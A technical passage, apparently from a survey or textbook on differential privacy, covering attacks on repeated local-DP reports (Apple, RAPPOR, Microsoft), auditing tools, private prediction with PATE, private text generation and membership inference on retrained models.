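In the settings that Gadotti and colleagues studied, ε was 4 for emojis and 8 for web domains. Jun Tang and colleagues had found these values in 2017 by reverse-engineering Apple's software. Each device sent one report of each kind per day, and Apple set no limit on the total. Under basic composition, ε for the emoji reports adds up to 28 after a week and 720 after 180 days, and ε for the web reports is twice as large. Apple can change these parameters, so the results below apply to those settings and not necessarily to a current iPhone.

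At ε = 4, the phone flips each bit with a probability of about 12%. A typical report contains about 123 ones, nearly all of them noise. The typed emoji's position holds a one 88% of the time, but in a typical report the positions of about 310 of the 2,600 emojis also hold a one. At ε = 8, the flip probability is only 1.8% and a report has about 19 ones. But Apple's list has 250,000 web domains, and about 4,700 of them share those 19 positions, so an observer can learn little from one report about which site a person visited.

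The adversary can easily compute the probability of a report given an emoji, because they know the hash function and can count how many bits the phone must have flipped. An emoji whose position holds a one is e^ε times as likely to have produced the report as an emoji whose position holds a zero. That factor is about 55 at ε = 4 and about 3,000 at ε = 8.

### Inferring a habit

A hospital patient's diagnosis stays the same from one query to the next, but a phone may report a different emoji every day, so the adversary cannot simply average the noise away. The user's habits do persist, and Gadotti and colleagues designed an attack to infer them.

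The adversary sorts the objects of interest into groups called pools. For skin tone, there are six pools of 228 emojis each, one per tone, and the remaining 1,232 emojis form a neutral pool. The adversary tries to find the user's preferred pool, whichever of the six they choose from most often. Two numbers describe how strongly a user's choices reveal their preferred pool. Relevant interest, γ, is the share of all their choices that fall in any of the six pools. Polarization, δ, is the share of those choices that fall in the preferred pool. Someone with γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.8 picks an emoji in their preferred tone 24% of the time.

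The adversary knows neither number, so the attack uses a hierarchical model, in which unknown habits generate unknown choices and the choices generate the reports. The model gives each pool the same prior probability of being the preferred one, and treats all possible values of γ and δ as equally likely. On each day, the user chooses from the preferred pool with probability γδ, from the neutral pool with probability 1 − γ, and from the other five with the remaining probability, split evenly. Within a pool, they choose emojis in proportion to the emojis' general popularity. The phone then applies Count Mean Sketch. The score of pool i, which is proportional to its posterior probability, is

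score(i) ∝ ∫∫ ∏ₜ Σ_z Pr[report t | z] · Pr[z | i, γ, δ] dδ dγ.

The sum covers every emoji z that might have produced the report on day t. The product multiplies the evidence from all the days, and the integrals average over the unknown habits. The integrals are outside the product because the same γ and δ apply to every day. Dividing the best pool's score by the total of all the scores gives a confidence value, the model's probability that this pool is the right one. The adversary can set a threshold and make no guess about users whose confidence value is below it.

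For Count Mean Sketch, the sum for each report is proportional to 1 + (e^ε − 1)·s, where s is the total probability, under the assumed habits, of the emojis whose positions hold a one. In a pool of 228 equally popular emojis, about 12% will have ones by chance, give or take 2 percentage points. The emoji that the user typed adds only about 0.3 points to the expected share of its pool, far less than the chance variation. If a few emojis account for most use and the adversary knows which, chance ones at the rarely used emojis hardly affect s, and the real signal is easier to detect.

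### How well the attack works

Gadotti and colleagues simulated 150,000 users for each setting, drawing each user's preferred pool, relevant interest and polarization at random. They compared an adversary who knows roughly how popular each object is with one who assumes all objects are equally popular. The first adversary estimated popularity from a million noisy reports by other people, using Apple's method. Any company that runs Count Mean Sketch can do this, since the system is designed to estimate popularity.

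The table gives the area under the precision curve. Precision is the share of the adversary's guesses that are correct. The area is the average precision across all levels of selectivity, from guessing about everyone to guessing only when the adversary is most confident. Random guessing would score 0.17 for emojis and 0.20 for news sites.

| Target | Adversary | 7 reports | 30 | 90 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
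| Emoji skin tone, ε = 4 | Knows popularity | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| | Assumes equal popularity | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| | Sees the true emojis | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| News sites, ε = 8 | Knows popularity | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Assumes equal popularity | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| | Sees the true sites | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the better-informed adversary guessed the skin tone of every user, 29% of its guesses were right after 7 reports and 64% after 180. When it guessed only for the 5% of users with the highest confidence values, it made no mistakes after 90 reports. The attack was less effective against users with unusual tastes. When Gadotti and colleagues gave each user individual preferences within the pools, the area after 180 reports fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for moderate departures from general popularity, and to 0.37 for large ones.

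The news test used 60 English-language news sites, divided into five pools from left to right according to ratings by the company AllSides. After 90 reports, the attack was right 91% of the time about strongly polarized users who visited these sites on 20% of occasions. It was right 40% of the time about users who read a mixture of outlets, and 25% of the time about those who visited the sites on less than 1% of occasions. The attack infers only a reading habit, so to infer someone's politics, the adversary must also assume that people mostly read news they agree with.

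Knowing popularity made almost no difference for news sites, because the pools contain only about 12 sites each and one real visit stands out. The higher ε also contributed. When Gadotti and colleagues reran the news test with different settings, the area after 180 reports for the less informed adversary was 0.97 at ε = 8, 0.88 at ε = 4, 0.40 at ε = 1 and 0.20 at ε = 0.1. The last figure is no better than guessing, although basic composition gives a total ε of 18 for those 180 reports. At ε = 0.1, the mean log-likelihood ratio between two given sites is only about 0.0025 per report. Even if a user visited the same site every day, 180 reports would add up to only 0.45 on average, enough to raise an adversary's confidence from 50% to 61%.

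However, lowering ε that far would make the statistics useless. With 100 million reports, the average error in the estimated popularity of all but the least popular sites was about 19% at ε = 8 and 175% at ε = 1. Hashing added almost no protection, since the attack's results barely changed when it was removed and every site had its own position. Two sites may share a position under one hash function, but the device picks a new function for each report, so the accidental matches average out.

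Because the simulated users reveal more than real ones, Gadotti and colleagues repeated the emoji test on about 18,000 Twitter users, applying Count Mean Sketch to the emojis in their tweets. Most of these users strongly favoured one tone, but for 72% of them, emojis that come in skin tones made up less than 20% of the emojis they used. The adversary was right about more than half of all users at every number of reports tested. For the fifth of users about whom it was most confident, precision was 61% after 7 reports and 82.5% after 180. To reach 95%, the adversary had to limit its guesses to a tenth of users. Random guessing is a weak baseline if most people prefer the same tone, but the attack did not exploit any such preference because it gave all tones equal prior probability.

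The confidence values were accurate in every test. Guesses that the attack rated 80% likely to be right were right about 80% of the time. This is unsurprising for simulated users, whose habits came from the distributions that the model assumes, but more impressive for the Twitter data. An adversary can therefore tell from the noisy reports alone which users are easy targets. The adversary can also rerun the attack on the same reports with different pools, for example to infer gender.

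### Removing identifiers

The attack works only if the adversary knows which reports came from the same device. Apple has stated that its servers discard user identifiers and IP addresses when reports arrive, so that nobody can link the reports later. If so, an adversary with access to the stored data can use only one report per user. Apple also disputed the earlier criticism by Tang and colleagues, saying the system offered far more protection than they had acknowledged.

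Gadotti and colleagues reply that discarding identifiers is an organizational measure that users have to trust, whereas local DP is meant to protect them from a company they do not trust. They argue that if users could rely on Apple to remove identifiers, the noise would be mostly unnecessary, because unlinked true values would already be private in most settings. A company that has always discarded identifiers could start keeping one target's reports at any time, and it would already have the popularity estimates that the attack needs.

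Both positions are reasonable because they concern different adversaries. The experiments simulate Apple's mechanism and show that, at these settings, the noise alone gives little long-term protection to people with strong habits, so their protection depends mainly on the deletion. The experiments do not show that Apple or anyone else has linked real users' reports. A company can instead send reports through an intermediary that shuffles them, as Apple and Google did for statistics from their COVID-19 exposure notifications. Users must then trust the intermediary and the company not to work together to link the reports again.

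### Storing the noise: Google's RAPPOR

A device can also prevent averaging by reusing its noise, a technique called memoization. Erlingsson and colleagues built RAPPOR on this idea for Google's Chrome browser. To report a homepage, the browser hashes the page's address with h hash functions and sets the corresponding bits to one in a vector called a Bloom filter. It then adds noise in two rounds.

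In the permanent round, the browser replaces each bit with a random one with probability f, and otherwise keeps it. It stores the result and uses it in place of the true vector every time it reports that homepage. The instantaneous round adds new noise for each report. The browser sends a one with probability q where the stored bit is one, and with probability p where the stored bit is zero. Since the second round never goes back to the true vector, all the reports are post-processing of the stored one. However many there are, they satisfy DP with

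ε∞ = 2h · ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2)).

Chrome used h = 2, f = 0.75, q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 to collect homepages from about 14 million users who had agreed to share statistics. A single report had an ε of 0.53, and the formula gives ε∞ ≈ 2.04 for an unlimited number of reports. Under basic composition, the total ε for four reports with independent noise would exceed that. An adversary who watches one Chrome user forever can multiply the odds on a given homepage by at most 7.7, which raises a prior of 50% to 89% and a prior of 0.1% to 0.8%. For about 14% of users, the permanent round sets both of their homepage's bits to zero, and further reports only strengthen the evidence against the true answer.

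Sending the stored vector directly would satisfy the same long-run bound. But the vector would be the same in every report, so it could be used to track the user. The instantaneous round makes tracking harder and gives stronger protection against someone who sees only one report.

### When the value changes

RAPPOR's bound applies to reports of one value. If the user changes their homepage, the browser draws new permanent noise for the new address. Erlingsson and colleagues consider a user who alternates between two values. An adversary who separates the odd and even reports can eventually learn both stored vectors, but still cannot be certain of either true value. Privacy is weaker when the values are related. If a device reported its owner's age in days, it would draw new permanent noise every day. Each draw would give another independent measurement of the same birthday, and over time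 the reports would reveal it. Someone with several devices or accounts has a similar problem, because each stores separate noise for the same value.

Microsoft wanted to know how many seconds people spend using each app, a number that changes slightly almost every day. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, point out that ordinary memoization hardly helps, since 3,600 seconds and 3,607 seconds are different values with independent noise. To estimate average use, their mechanism has each device send a single bit. The probability of sending a one rises linearly from 1/(e^ε + 1) for no use to e^ε/(e^ε + 1) for the maximum, or from 27% to 73% at ε = 1. Before adding noise, the device randomly rounds the usage figure to a coarser level in a way that keeps the average correct. It then stores one noisy answer for each level. A user whose behaviour stays about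 the same therefore keeps a guarantee of ε through any number of reports. Microsoft deployed these methods on millions of Windows 10 devices.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoization violates the formal definition of DP when the privacy unit is a user's whole sequence of values. If a device always gives its stored answer, a user whose value never changes can never produce two different answers, but a user whose value changes can. No finite ε allows an output that is possible for one user and impossible for another. Two different answers reveal only that the value changed, not what it was before or after. Their full design adds a second round of noise, as RAPPOR does, to hide the change as well.

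*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi and Palamidessi, 2022) works out the worst case for users whose values keep changing. RAPPOR's long-run bound applies separately to each distinct value, so the total privacy loss for someone who reports k values can reach kε∞. With Chrome's parameters, the total for 100 different values would be about 204. Microsoft's method for histograms groups similar values into buckets and limits the total to the number of buckets times ε. The timing of changes in someone's behaviour can also be revealing, especially if the changes follow a pattern the adversary recognizes.

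The paper's own method, LOLOHA, further reduces the number of stored answers. Each device picks a hash function that maps all possible values to g numbers, and stores one noisy answer for each number. The total privacy loss stays at or below gε∞ however often the true value changes, and g can be as small as 2. But each report carries less information, because many values share the same number.

### Measuring epsilon over repeated reports

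The bounds above come from proofs. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi, 2023) introduced LDP-Auditor, a tool that measures privacy loss by experiment. A local mechanism is much easier to audit than a trained model because it runs almost instantly, so the auditor can repeat it as often as necessary.

The auditor chooses two values and simulates a million devices for each. Every device reports its value repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, and an attack guesses the value from the whole series of reports. Each series counts as one trial. The tool converts the attack's true and false positive rates into a lower bound on ε with 99% confidence, as in a membership audit, treating a guess of the first value as an answer of "in". With this many trials, the bound cannot exceed 12.025.

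The attack is a form of averaging. For each report, it adds one point to every value the report supports, such as every value whose bit is one, and then picks the value with the most points. For mechanisms that add Laplace or Gaussian noise directly, it sums the reports and picks the value with the largest total.

Arcolezi tested ten mechanisms with 5 to 500 reports, each at an ε between 0.25 and 1. With at least 250 reports and an ε of 0.75 or more, nearly all the pure-DP mechanisms reached the ceiling of 12.025. At ε = 0.25, none reached it even after 500 reports, for which basic composition allows a total of 125. The exception among the pure mechanisms was generalized randomized response, which sends the true value with a somewhat higher probability than each alternative. It gave the highest measured ε of all the mechanisms when there were two possible values, but the lowest of the pure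 mechanisms when there were 100. At ε = 1 with 100 values, a device sends the true value 2.7% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. After 500 reports, the adversary can expect to see the true value about 13 times and every other value about 5 times, so some wrong value will occasionally come out ahead by chance.

Arcolezi sees a substantial gap between theory and practice in these results, and suggests that audits can help companies avoid adding more noise than they need. The measurements do not support that advice, since a bound may be low only because the attack was weak. With two possible values and 500 reports at ε = 0.25, a majority vote is wrong about 0.25% of the time, which gives a bound of about 6. If the auditor instead answers with the first value only when it appears in at least 265 of the reports, the true positive rate is still about 93%, but the false positive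 rate drops to roughly 2 in 100,000. The bound then rises above 10, although the mechanism and the reports have not changed.

Another of Arcolezi's experiments shows that a low measured ε can be misleading. Each device hashed its value to a single bit and sent both the bit and the hash function, with no noise. The attack chose at random among the values consistent with the bit, and the measured ε was below 1. But half of all hash functions give the two candidate values different bits, and in those cases the report reveals which one is correct. An auditor who answered only in those cases would make no false positives, so no finite ε applies. Arcolezi notes that hashing has no proven DP guarantee, but suggests that it may add some privacy in systems such as Apple's. Experiments by Gadotti and colleagues suggest that little of this protection remains after many reports from the same user.

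LDP-Auditor has been more useful for finding mistakes. Arcolezi used it on the Python package pure-LDP and measured values of ε above the claimed ones. In two mechanisms, the code first applied noise that could set any bit to one, then set the user's true bit to one with the intended probability. If the second step did not set the true bit to one but the noise already had, the code failed to reset it to zero, so devices sent it as a one too often. In optimal unary encoding, this mistake turns a claimed ε of 0.5 into a true ε of about 1.3. The package's developer corrected it after hearing from Arcolezi.

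The tool can also audit memoization. If a device stores one noisy answer and always repeats it, auditing a thousand reports is the same as auditing one. For a system that adds two rounds of noise, such as RAPPOR, the auditor runs the averaging attack on a long series of reports and compares the result with ε∞ rather than with a total that grows with every report.

### Stored noise in language-model agents

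AI agents that share a user's data with outside services face the same choice between fresh and stored noise. In RootGuard, the method by Anshumaan and colleagues described in the previous section, an agent adds noise to each health measurement once and reuses the result.

In the most demanding test, a hostile service used all its repeated requests on one measurement, then asked once more for everything it needed to make a diagnosis. The agent used a privacy parameter of 0.1 for each noisy value, and the service had no prior knowledge about the patient. The table shows the average error of the service's best estimate across eight medical formulas.

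| Repeated requests | Fresh noise | Stored noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

With fresh noise, the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, as it does for a noisy count. Fresh noise protects privacy less well even after one request, because the final request provides a second independent answer.

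RootGuard can also make the diagnosis more accurate, since it does not have to divide the privacy budget among repeated answers. In conversations with a total budget of 2k + 1 answers at 0.1 each, where k is the number of measurements needed, the average error in the medical index was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with fresh noise. RootGuard also had the lower error when a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, ran the agent in 21,600 sessions, but those sessions did not test the reconstruction attack. Part of the gain comes from adding less noise to the measurements that matter most for the diagnosis, which makes them easier to reconstruct. In Anshumaan and colleagues' repeated-request test, this allocation lowered the adversary's error from 22.4% to 15.1%.

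They present longer conversations as an advantage for RootGuard, because a larger total budget allows more accurate answers. But a larger budget also reduces the noise on the stored values, which weakens the guarantee from the start. The repeated-request test above avoids this complication by comparing fresh and stored noise at the same level.

The limits of memoization on phones apply here as well. If a patient has another blood test next month, the agent needs new noise for the new result, and if the two results are similar, an adversary gets two noisy measurements of nearly the same value. RootGuard also sends the same noisy values to every service, so services that compare their records could recognize a patient by their combination of values. RAPPOR's second round of noise is meant to prevent this kind of tracking.

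## Services that spend privacy budget after training: private prediction and retrained models

A model that a company trains once with DP-SGD is a single release, and its replies are post-processing. Two common arrangements instead make a new release with each answer or model version. In private prediction, a service trains models without privacy protection and adds noise to each answer. Other companies keep retraining a model on overlapping data and publish every version.

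### Teachers that vote

The best-known method of private prediction is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, set out the steps that it shares with its successors:

1. The operator splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each part.
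2. For each query, every teacher votes for a label.
3. The service adds Gaussian noise to each label's vote count.
4. It returns the label with the highest noisy count and keeps the counts secret.

Each record belongs to one part, so it can affect only one teacher and change only one vote.

Suppose 50 teachers choose among five labels and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. One teacher votes for A if its training data includes the target's record and for B if not. The adversary knows how all the others vote. With n_c votes for label c, the probability that c wins is

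Pr[c] = ∫ (1/σ) φ((x − n_c)/σ) ∏_{i≠c} Φ((x − n_i)/σ) dx,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The integral covers every value x that the noisy count of c might take, and the product is the probability that all the other noisy counts fall below x.

| Label | Votes with the record | Votes without it | Wins with the record | Wins without it | Likelihood ratio |
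|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 13 | 72.5% | 46.9% | 1.54 |
| B | 12 | 13 | 22.2% | 46.9% | 0.47 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0.86 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 0.59% | 0.70% | 0.85 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.83 |

An answer of A multiplies the odds that the record is in the data by 1.54, and an answer of B more than halves them. If the record is in the data, the log-likelihood ratio averages about 0.14 per answer. Twenty answers to the same query, each with fresh noise, therefore raise a prior of 50% to about 94% if they carry the average amount of evidence. Publishing all five noisy counts would raise the average log-likelihood ratio to 0.25 per answer, so keeping them secret removes a little under half of the evidence.

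The leakage depends heavily on how close the vote is. If 46 of the 50 teachers chose A, one vote more or less would almost never change the winner, so the answer would reveal almost nothing. PATE's refined accounting assigns a smaller privacy loss to such queries. But this loss is calculated from the private votes, so an operator who wants to publish the total has to add noise to it too.

Real systems use more teachers and more noise. The experiments by Chadha and colleagues used 200 or 250 teachers and noise with standard deviations from 20 to 40. With a standard deviation of 40, each answer adds a privacy loss of at most ρ = 0.000625 under zero-concentrated DP. A thousand answers add up to at most ρ = 0.625, which converts to ε ≈ 6.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

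### Auditing one query at a time

Chadha and colleagues audited PATE and three methods that build on the same idea. In CaPC, the teachers belong to separate organizations with fixed datasets, whereas PATE assigns records to teachers at random. In PromptPATE, every teacher is the same language model with a different private example in its prompt. Private-kNN draws a random sample of the records instead of training teachers, finds the sampled records most similar to the query, and counts their labels as votes.

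The audit used three adversaries. The first adds an ordinary record to the data, then repeatedly sends that record as a query. The second does the same with a mislabelled record, which is more likely to change a teacher's vote. The third also plants a harmful record but does not control the queries, which come from an ordinary test set.

With ten labels and a thousand queries, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible series of answers, far too many to compare directly. Chadha and colleagues therefore measured each query separately and combined the results. An auditor cannot do this by adding up lower bounds on ε, because composition theorems for (ε, δ) give only an upper limit on the total, and the true total may be much smaller than the sum. For example, the hundred Gaussian counts in the first section together satisfy ε ≈ 5.8, but an auditor who added up a correct lower bound of 0.1 for each would get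 10 and wrongly conclude that the guarantee fails.

Rényi divergences of independent releases add up exactly, so an auditor can add lower bounds on them. To obtain one for a single query, the auditor reduces the answer to a yes-or-no test, such as whether the label was A. If the answer is yes with probability p when the record is in the data and q when it is not, the divergence of order α is at least

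ln(p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

Confidence limits on p and q turn this into a valid statistical bound. The test loses little information in the 50-teacher example, where it gives 0.233 at α = 2, compared with 0.240 for all five labels.

At realistic noise levels, each answer reveals so little that the audit needs about 100 million runs per query. Training 200 teachers that many times is infeasible, so Chadha and colleagues trained enough to estimate how often teachers vote for each label, then simulated the rest. For PATE and CaPC, summing the results over queries only approximates the leakage of the whole series, because one set of teachers answers every query and the answers share the randomness of training. This problem does not arise in PromptPATE, where the noise is the only source of randomness.

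Under repeated queries, PATE leaked least relative to the exact calculation, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE came close to the maximum. Leakage was higher in systems where one record can change a vote more reliably. Each PromptPATE teacher sees a single private example, so replacing that example can change its vote every time. In PATE, random assignment makes the effect less predictable, and a mislabelled record leaked more than an ordinary one.

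The adversary without control of the queries learned much less from all of the methods. Leakage from PATE was negligible. Teachers agree on most ordinary queries, and one record rarely changes a teacher's answers to many different queries. Leakage from PromptPATE remained significant, because a planted example can instruct the language model to give the same answer to every query. Weak attacks may also explain some of the reduction in leakage. Chadha and colleagues tried a more sophisticated way of designing harmful records for PATE, and it did no better than mislabelling. In Private-kNN, however, an adversary who could choose a record's numerical representation freely, rather than pick one from the available data, doubled the measured leakage on text tasks.

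Chadha and colleagues say they plot their results as values of ε for readability. The conversion they use is valid only for upper bounds, so the comparisons between adversaries are more reliable than the individual ε values.

### The student model

A service can defeat repeated queries by storing its answers, as the phones and browsers in the previous section store their noise. PATE offers a more lasting solution. The operator uses the teachers to label a fixed set of public examples, trains a new model (the student) on those labels, and then stops using the teachers. Only the labels are releases. The student is post-processing, so people can query it indefinitely without using more of the privacy budget. With 1,000 labels and noise with a standard deviation of 40, the student's guarantee stays at ε ≈ 6.5.

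The operator, rather than the adversary, also chooses the queries. A useful student needs varied, ordinary examples, since a thousand labels for the same example would teach it very little. The relevant audit result is therefore the lower leakage under ordinary queries. Training the student may not remove the information that the labels leak.

### Generating text while tracking the adversary's beliefs

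Text is harder to budget for because each token (a word or part of a word) is a separate answer, and a passage contains hundreds. PMixED, an earlier DP method, moves the private models' predictions towards those of a public model until each token fits its share of the budget. The longer the service runs, the smaller that share becomes and the less the private data contributes.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, instead scale the noise to how much the output would vary if the private data were different. They took 2,064 records, nearly all of them Wikipedia articles, and formed 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, on each subset and picked one version at random to be the real one. The adversary may know every record and all 128 models, but not which model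 is real. For each token, the service takes these steps:

1. A public model lists the 200 most likely next tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models votes for one of them.
3. The service measures how much the votes disagree, weighting each model by the adversary's current probability that it is the real one.
4. It adds Gaussian noise, scaled to that disagreement, to the real model's vote. It then releases the token with the highest noisy score among those that received any votes.
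5. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

A vote is a vector with a one for the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. If v_s is the vote of model s, R the noisy vote and Σ the covariance of the noise, the update is

P_new(s) ∝ P_old(s) · exp(−½ (R − v_s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − v_s)).

The exponential is proportional to the likelihood of R if s is the real model. If the noise has no component in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces Σ⁻¹. The service never publishes R, so this calculation assumes the adversary has more information than the tokens contain.

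The service has to keep updating the probabilities because noise based on the starting ones would protect only against someone who had seen no earlier tokens. When all 128 models agree, the token reveals nothing about which model is real, so the service adds no noise. When each model voted for its most likely token, all 128 agreed at 83% of positions.

The guarantee limits the mutual information between the real model's identity and the released text, which is the average amount by which the text reduces the adversary's uncertainty. With a budget of b per token, T tokens reveal at most bT. An adversary who guesses whether a record is in the real model's subset starts at 50%, and can succeed with probability at most

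½ + √(bT/2).

At b = 2⁻³², a million tokens have a total budget of 0.00023, which gives a limit of 51.08%. If users may pool their answers, T must include every token the service has released to any of them.

Since there are only 128 possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could also estimate the actual leakage. They subtracted the average entropy of the final probabilities from ln 128, the entropy at the start. In sessions of 4,096 tokens at three budgets, the leakage was about 17% of the amount counted against the budget, probably because the accounting adds b for every token, including the many on which the models agree.

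### How the mutual-information guarantee differs from DP

Differential privacy limits the effect of a record on the output for every possible dataset. The mutual-information guarantee is an average over a random choice the operator makes, here which of the 128 subsets is real, so it can allow rare but severe failures. In principle, a mechanism could reveal the real model outright about once in 20,000 runs and still stay within a budget of 0.00023, much as δ permits rare failures under approximate DP. The Gaussian noise used here does not fail in that way, but the guarantee alone does not rule out such failures.

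The two guarantees also protect different secrets. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's method hides whether a record is in the real model's subset, but not whether it is among the 2,064 records at all. Their test with planted records shows the difference. They forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a planted record to vote for its secret token. Without noise, the service almost always released that token when the real model was one of the 64, and almost never when it wasn't. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, it released the token about half the time in both cases.

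Membership in the real subset was therefore well hidden, but the planted record's content still appeared in the output. An adversary who did not know the corpus could learn that the record was somewhere in it. DP compares the output with the output from a dataset that lacks the record entirely. If no model trained without the record would produce the token, (ε, δ)-DP allows the token to appear with probability at most δ.

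At b = 2⁻³², the service predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned on all the articles without protection. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani then compared PMixED with a version of the service that samples its tokens, at settings where both methods limit membership inference to 73%, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1. Their method kept 98% of its possible gain over the public model at every length from 100 to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and between 1% and 3% at a million. But the 73% limits refer to different kinds of membership, and PMixED's is the stronger guarantee. The comparison also uses one small corpus and one small model, and PMixED's reported configuration has more private models than this corpus could support.

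### Comparing versions of a retrained model

An adversary who sees a model before and after an update can look for what changed. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain the danger with averages. Suppose a company publishes the average μ₀ of its first n − t records and later the average μ₁ of all n. Anyone can then calculate the average of the t new records as

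(nμ₁ − (n − t)μ₀) / t.

A record that is invisible in an average of 10,000 may stand out in an average of 10.

For a trained model, the adversary compares the two versions' losses on the target record. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the record's label, and a large fall suggests the update included the record. The adversary can use either the difference or the ratio of the two losses, and neither works better on every dataset. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, an adversary who knows only whether each version labelled the record correctly, and not the losses, gains nothing from seeing the earlier version.

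On a dataset of clothing images, the best attack identified the new records with 79% accuracy when the update contained ten of them, compared with 52% for attacks on the updated model alone. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the update contained 320 new records. Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether the adversary could tell which update added a record. On a set of everyday photographs, the attack was right 51% of the time with two updates and 38% with eight, compared with 25% and 6% for random guessing.

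For small model updates, training only on the new records usually leaked more than retraining on the whole dataset, but for larger updates it could leak less. Abrupt changes in the data also increased the leakage. When the new images showed birds and cars instead of cats and airplanes, the attack was 56% accurate if the change was gradual and 69% accurate if it was abrupt, because the model had to adapt closely to the few new examples.

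### When the evidence adds up

In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) derive the best possible membership test for a series of published averages, where a new batch of n normally distributed records arrives before each release. If the target's record arrives in one batch, the likelihood ratio depends only on the averages just before and just after that batch. The other releases add no information about the target, because they change in the same way whether or not the record arrived.

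Suppose each batch contains 10 records and the target's value lies 5 standard deviations from the population mean. The target shifts the average of its own batch by 1.6 standard errors, but after ten batches it shifts the overall average by 0.5 standard errors. At a false positive rate of 1%, an adversary who sees the releases just before and after the target's batch was added detects the target roughly 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for one who sees only the last release.

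If the same record enters several batches at known times, the log-likelihood ratios add up, as they do for repeated noisy counts. The number of published versions therefore matters less than how many of them involved new training on the target's record. If a company trains each version's update on different people with a guarantee of ε, every person still has a guarantee of ε after ten versions. The privacy losses accumulate if it retrains on everybody each time.

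Michel and colleagues extended the test to models trained with DP-SGD by comparing the change in the model's parameters with the change the target record would cause. They split a training run into 2, 5 or 10 phases with separate data and released the model after each phase. At a proven ε of 8, their test was the only one whose lower bound stayed above zero as the number of releases grew. It gave tighter bounds when the auditor knew which phase contained the planted record, and when that phase came late in training. Jagielski and colleagues had audited much smaller values of ε, between 0.12 and 1.09. When the update used only new records, the proven values were 2.0 to 3.6 times the audit's lower bounds. When the update used the whole dataset, the lower bound was zero, but they say this is not robust evidence that such updates are safe.

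### Entries, exits and changes

Companies also remove records, for example when users ask them to, and an adversary can look for these removals too. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) summarizes work that found that deleting someone's record can put their data at greater risk if the adversary has the model from before and after the deletion. The paper itself studies a related leak, in which a company corrects one attribute of a record and an adversary can learn something about the change by comparing the two versions of the model.

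Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, try to reconstruct a record's whole history of entering and leaving the training data. Their adversary sends the record to every version of a model and notes how confidently each one predicts the label. To interpret these confidences, the adversary trains a similar sequence of models with known insertions and removals, then trains a neural network to recognize the patterns these leave. The experiments covered 80 updates for language models and 60 for image models, and some records entered and left more than once.

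Simpler attacks often got the timing of these events wrong. In one example, a record left the training data at the 36th version and returned at the 70th. An attack that examined each version separately put the return at the 46th, and one that looked for the largest change between neighbouring versions put it at the 40th. The model's confidence in the record's label kept fluctuating after the removal, sometimes by more than a real update would cause. The neural network did significantly better than these methods by using a longer stretch of the series.

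Dates alone can be sensitive. Fu and colleagues describe a user who asks a service many health questions during an illness. The service trains on the questions and later deletes them at the user's request. Someone who recovers the dates learns roughly when the user was ill. An adversary can do this afterwards, because some providers keep dated versions of their models available. The defences that Fu and colleagues tested, including differential privacy, reduced the risk but often made the models less accurate.

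### Budgets that cover more than one release

Evidence can accumulate even when the releases come from unrelated models. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an adversary knows that a person's data went into both of two models or into neither. Independent attacks on the two models each give a 75% probability of membership. If the adversary started at 50%, each attack has a likelihood ratio of 3, and together they give odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. Limiting each model separately cannot prevent this accumulation.

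Companies often publish a guarantee for each release or each month. Suppose a firm retrains a model every month on the same customers at ρ = 0.068. It can truthfully report ε ≈ 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for each model, but after twelve months the total is ρ ≈ 0.82, or ε ≈ 7.5 at the same δ. A monthly figure describes a customer's overall protection only if nobody can link the data from different months. That assumption fails for facts that rarely change, such as the country where someone lives.

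Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes daily page-view statistics with ε = 0.8 for one user's activity on one day. The general rule for converting this to a month of activity gives ε = 41.94, which Küchler and colleagues call overly pessimistic because it assumes that a user reads just as much every day. If Wikimedia added a monthly cap of 70 counted visits per user to its daily cap of 10, the monthly ε would be 6.72. The general rule also allows for statistics that combine several days. If each day's visits affect only that day's statistics, adding up the 31 daily ρ values gives a monthly ε of about 5.5 without a monthly cap.

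DPolicy applies many privacy budgets at once. A single lifetime budget would account for every release, but in a large organization it would soon be too high to give a meaningful guarantee. It would also treat a simple count and a machine-learning model alike, although useful models usually need a larger ε. Each DPolicy rule specifies which releases it covers, what it assumes about their use, the privacy unit, and the budget. Before approving a release, the system checks every rule that applies. It adds the new release's privacy loss to that of all earlier releases under the rule, and refuses the request if any total exceeds its budget.

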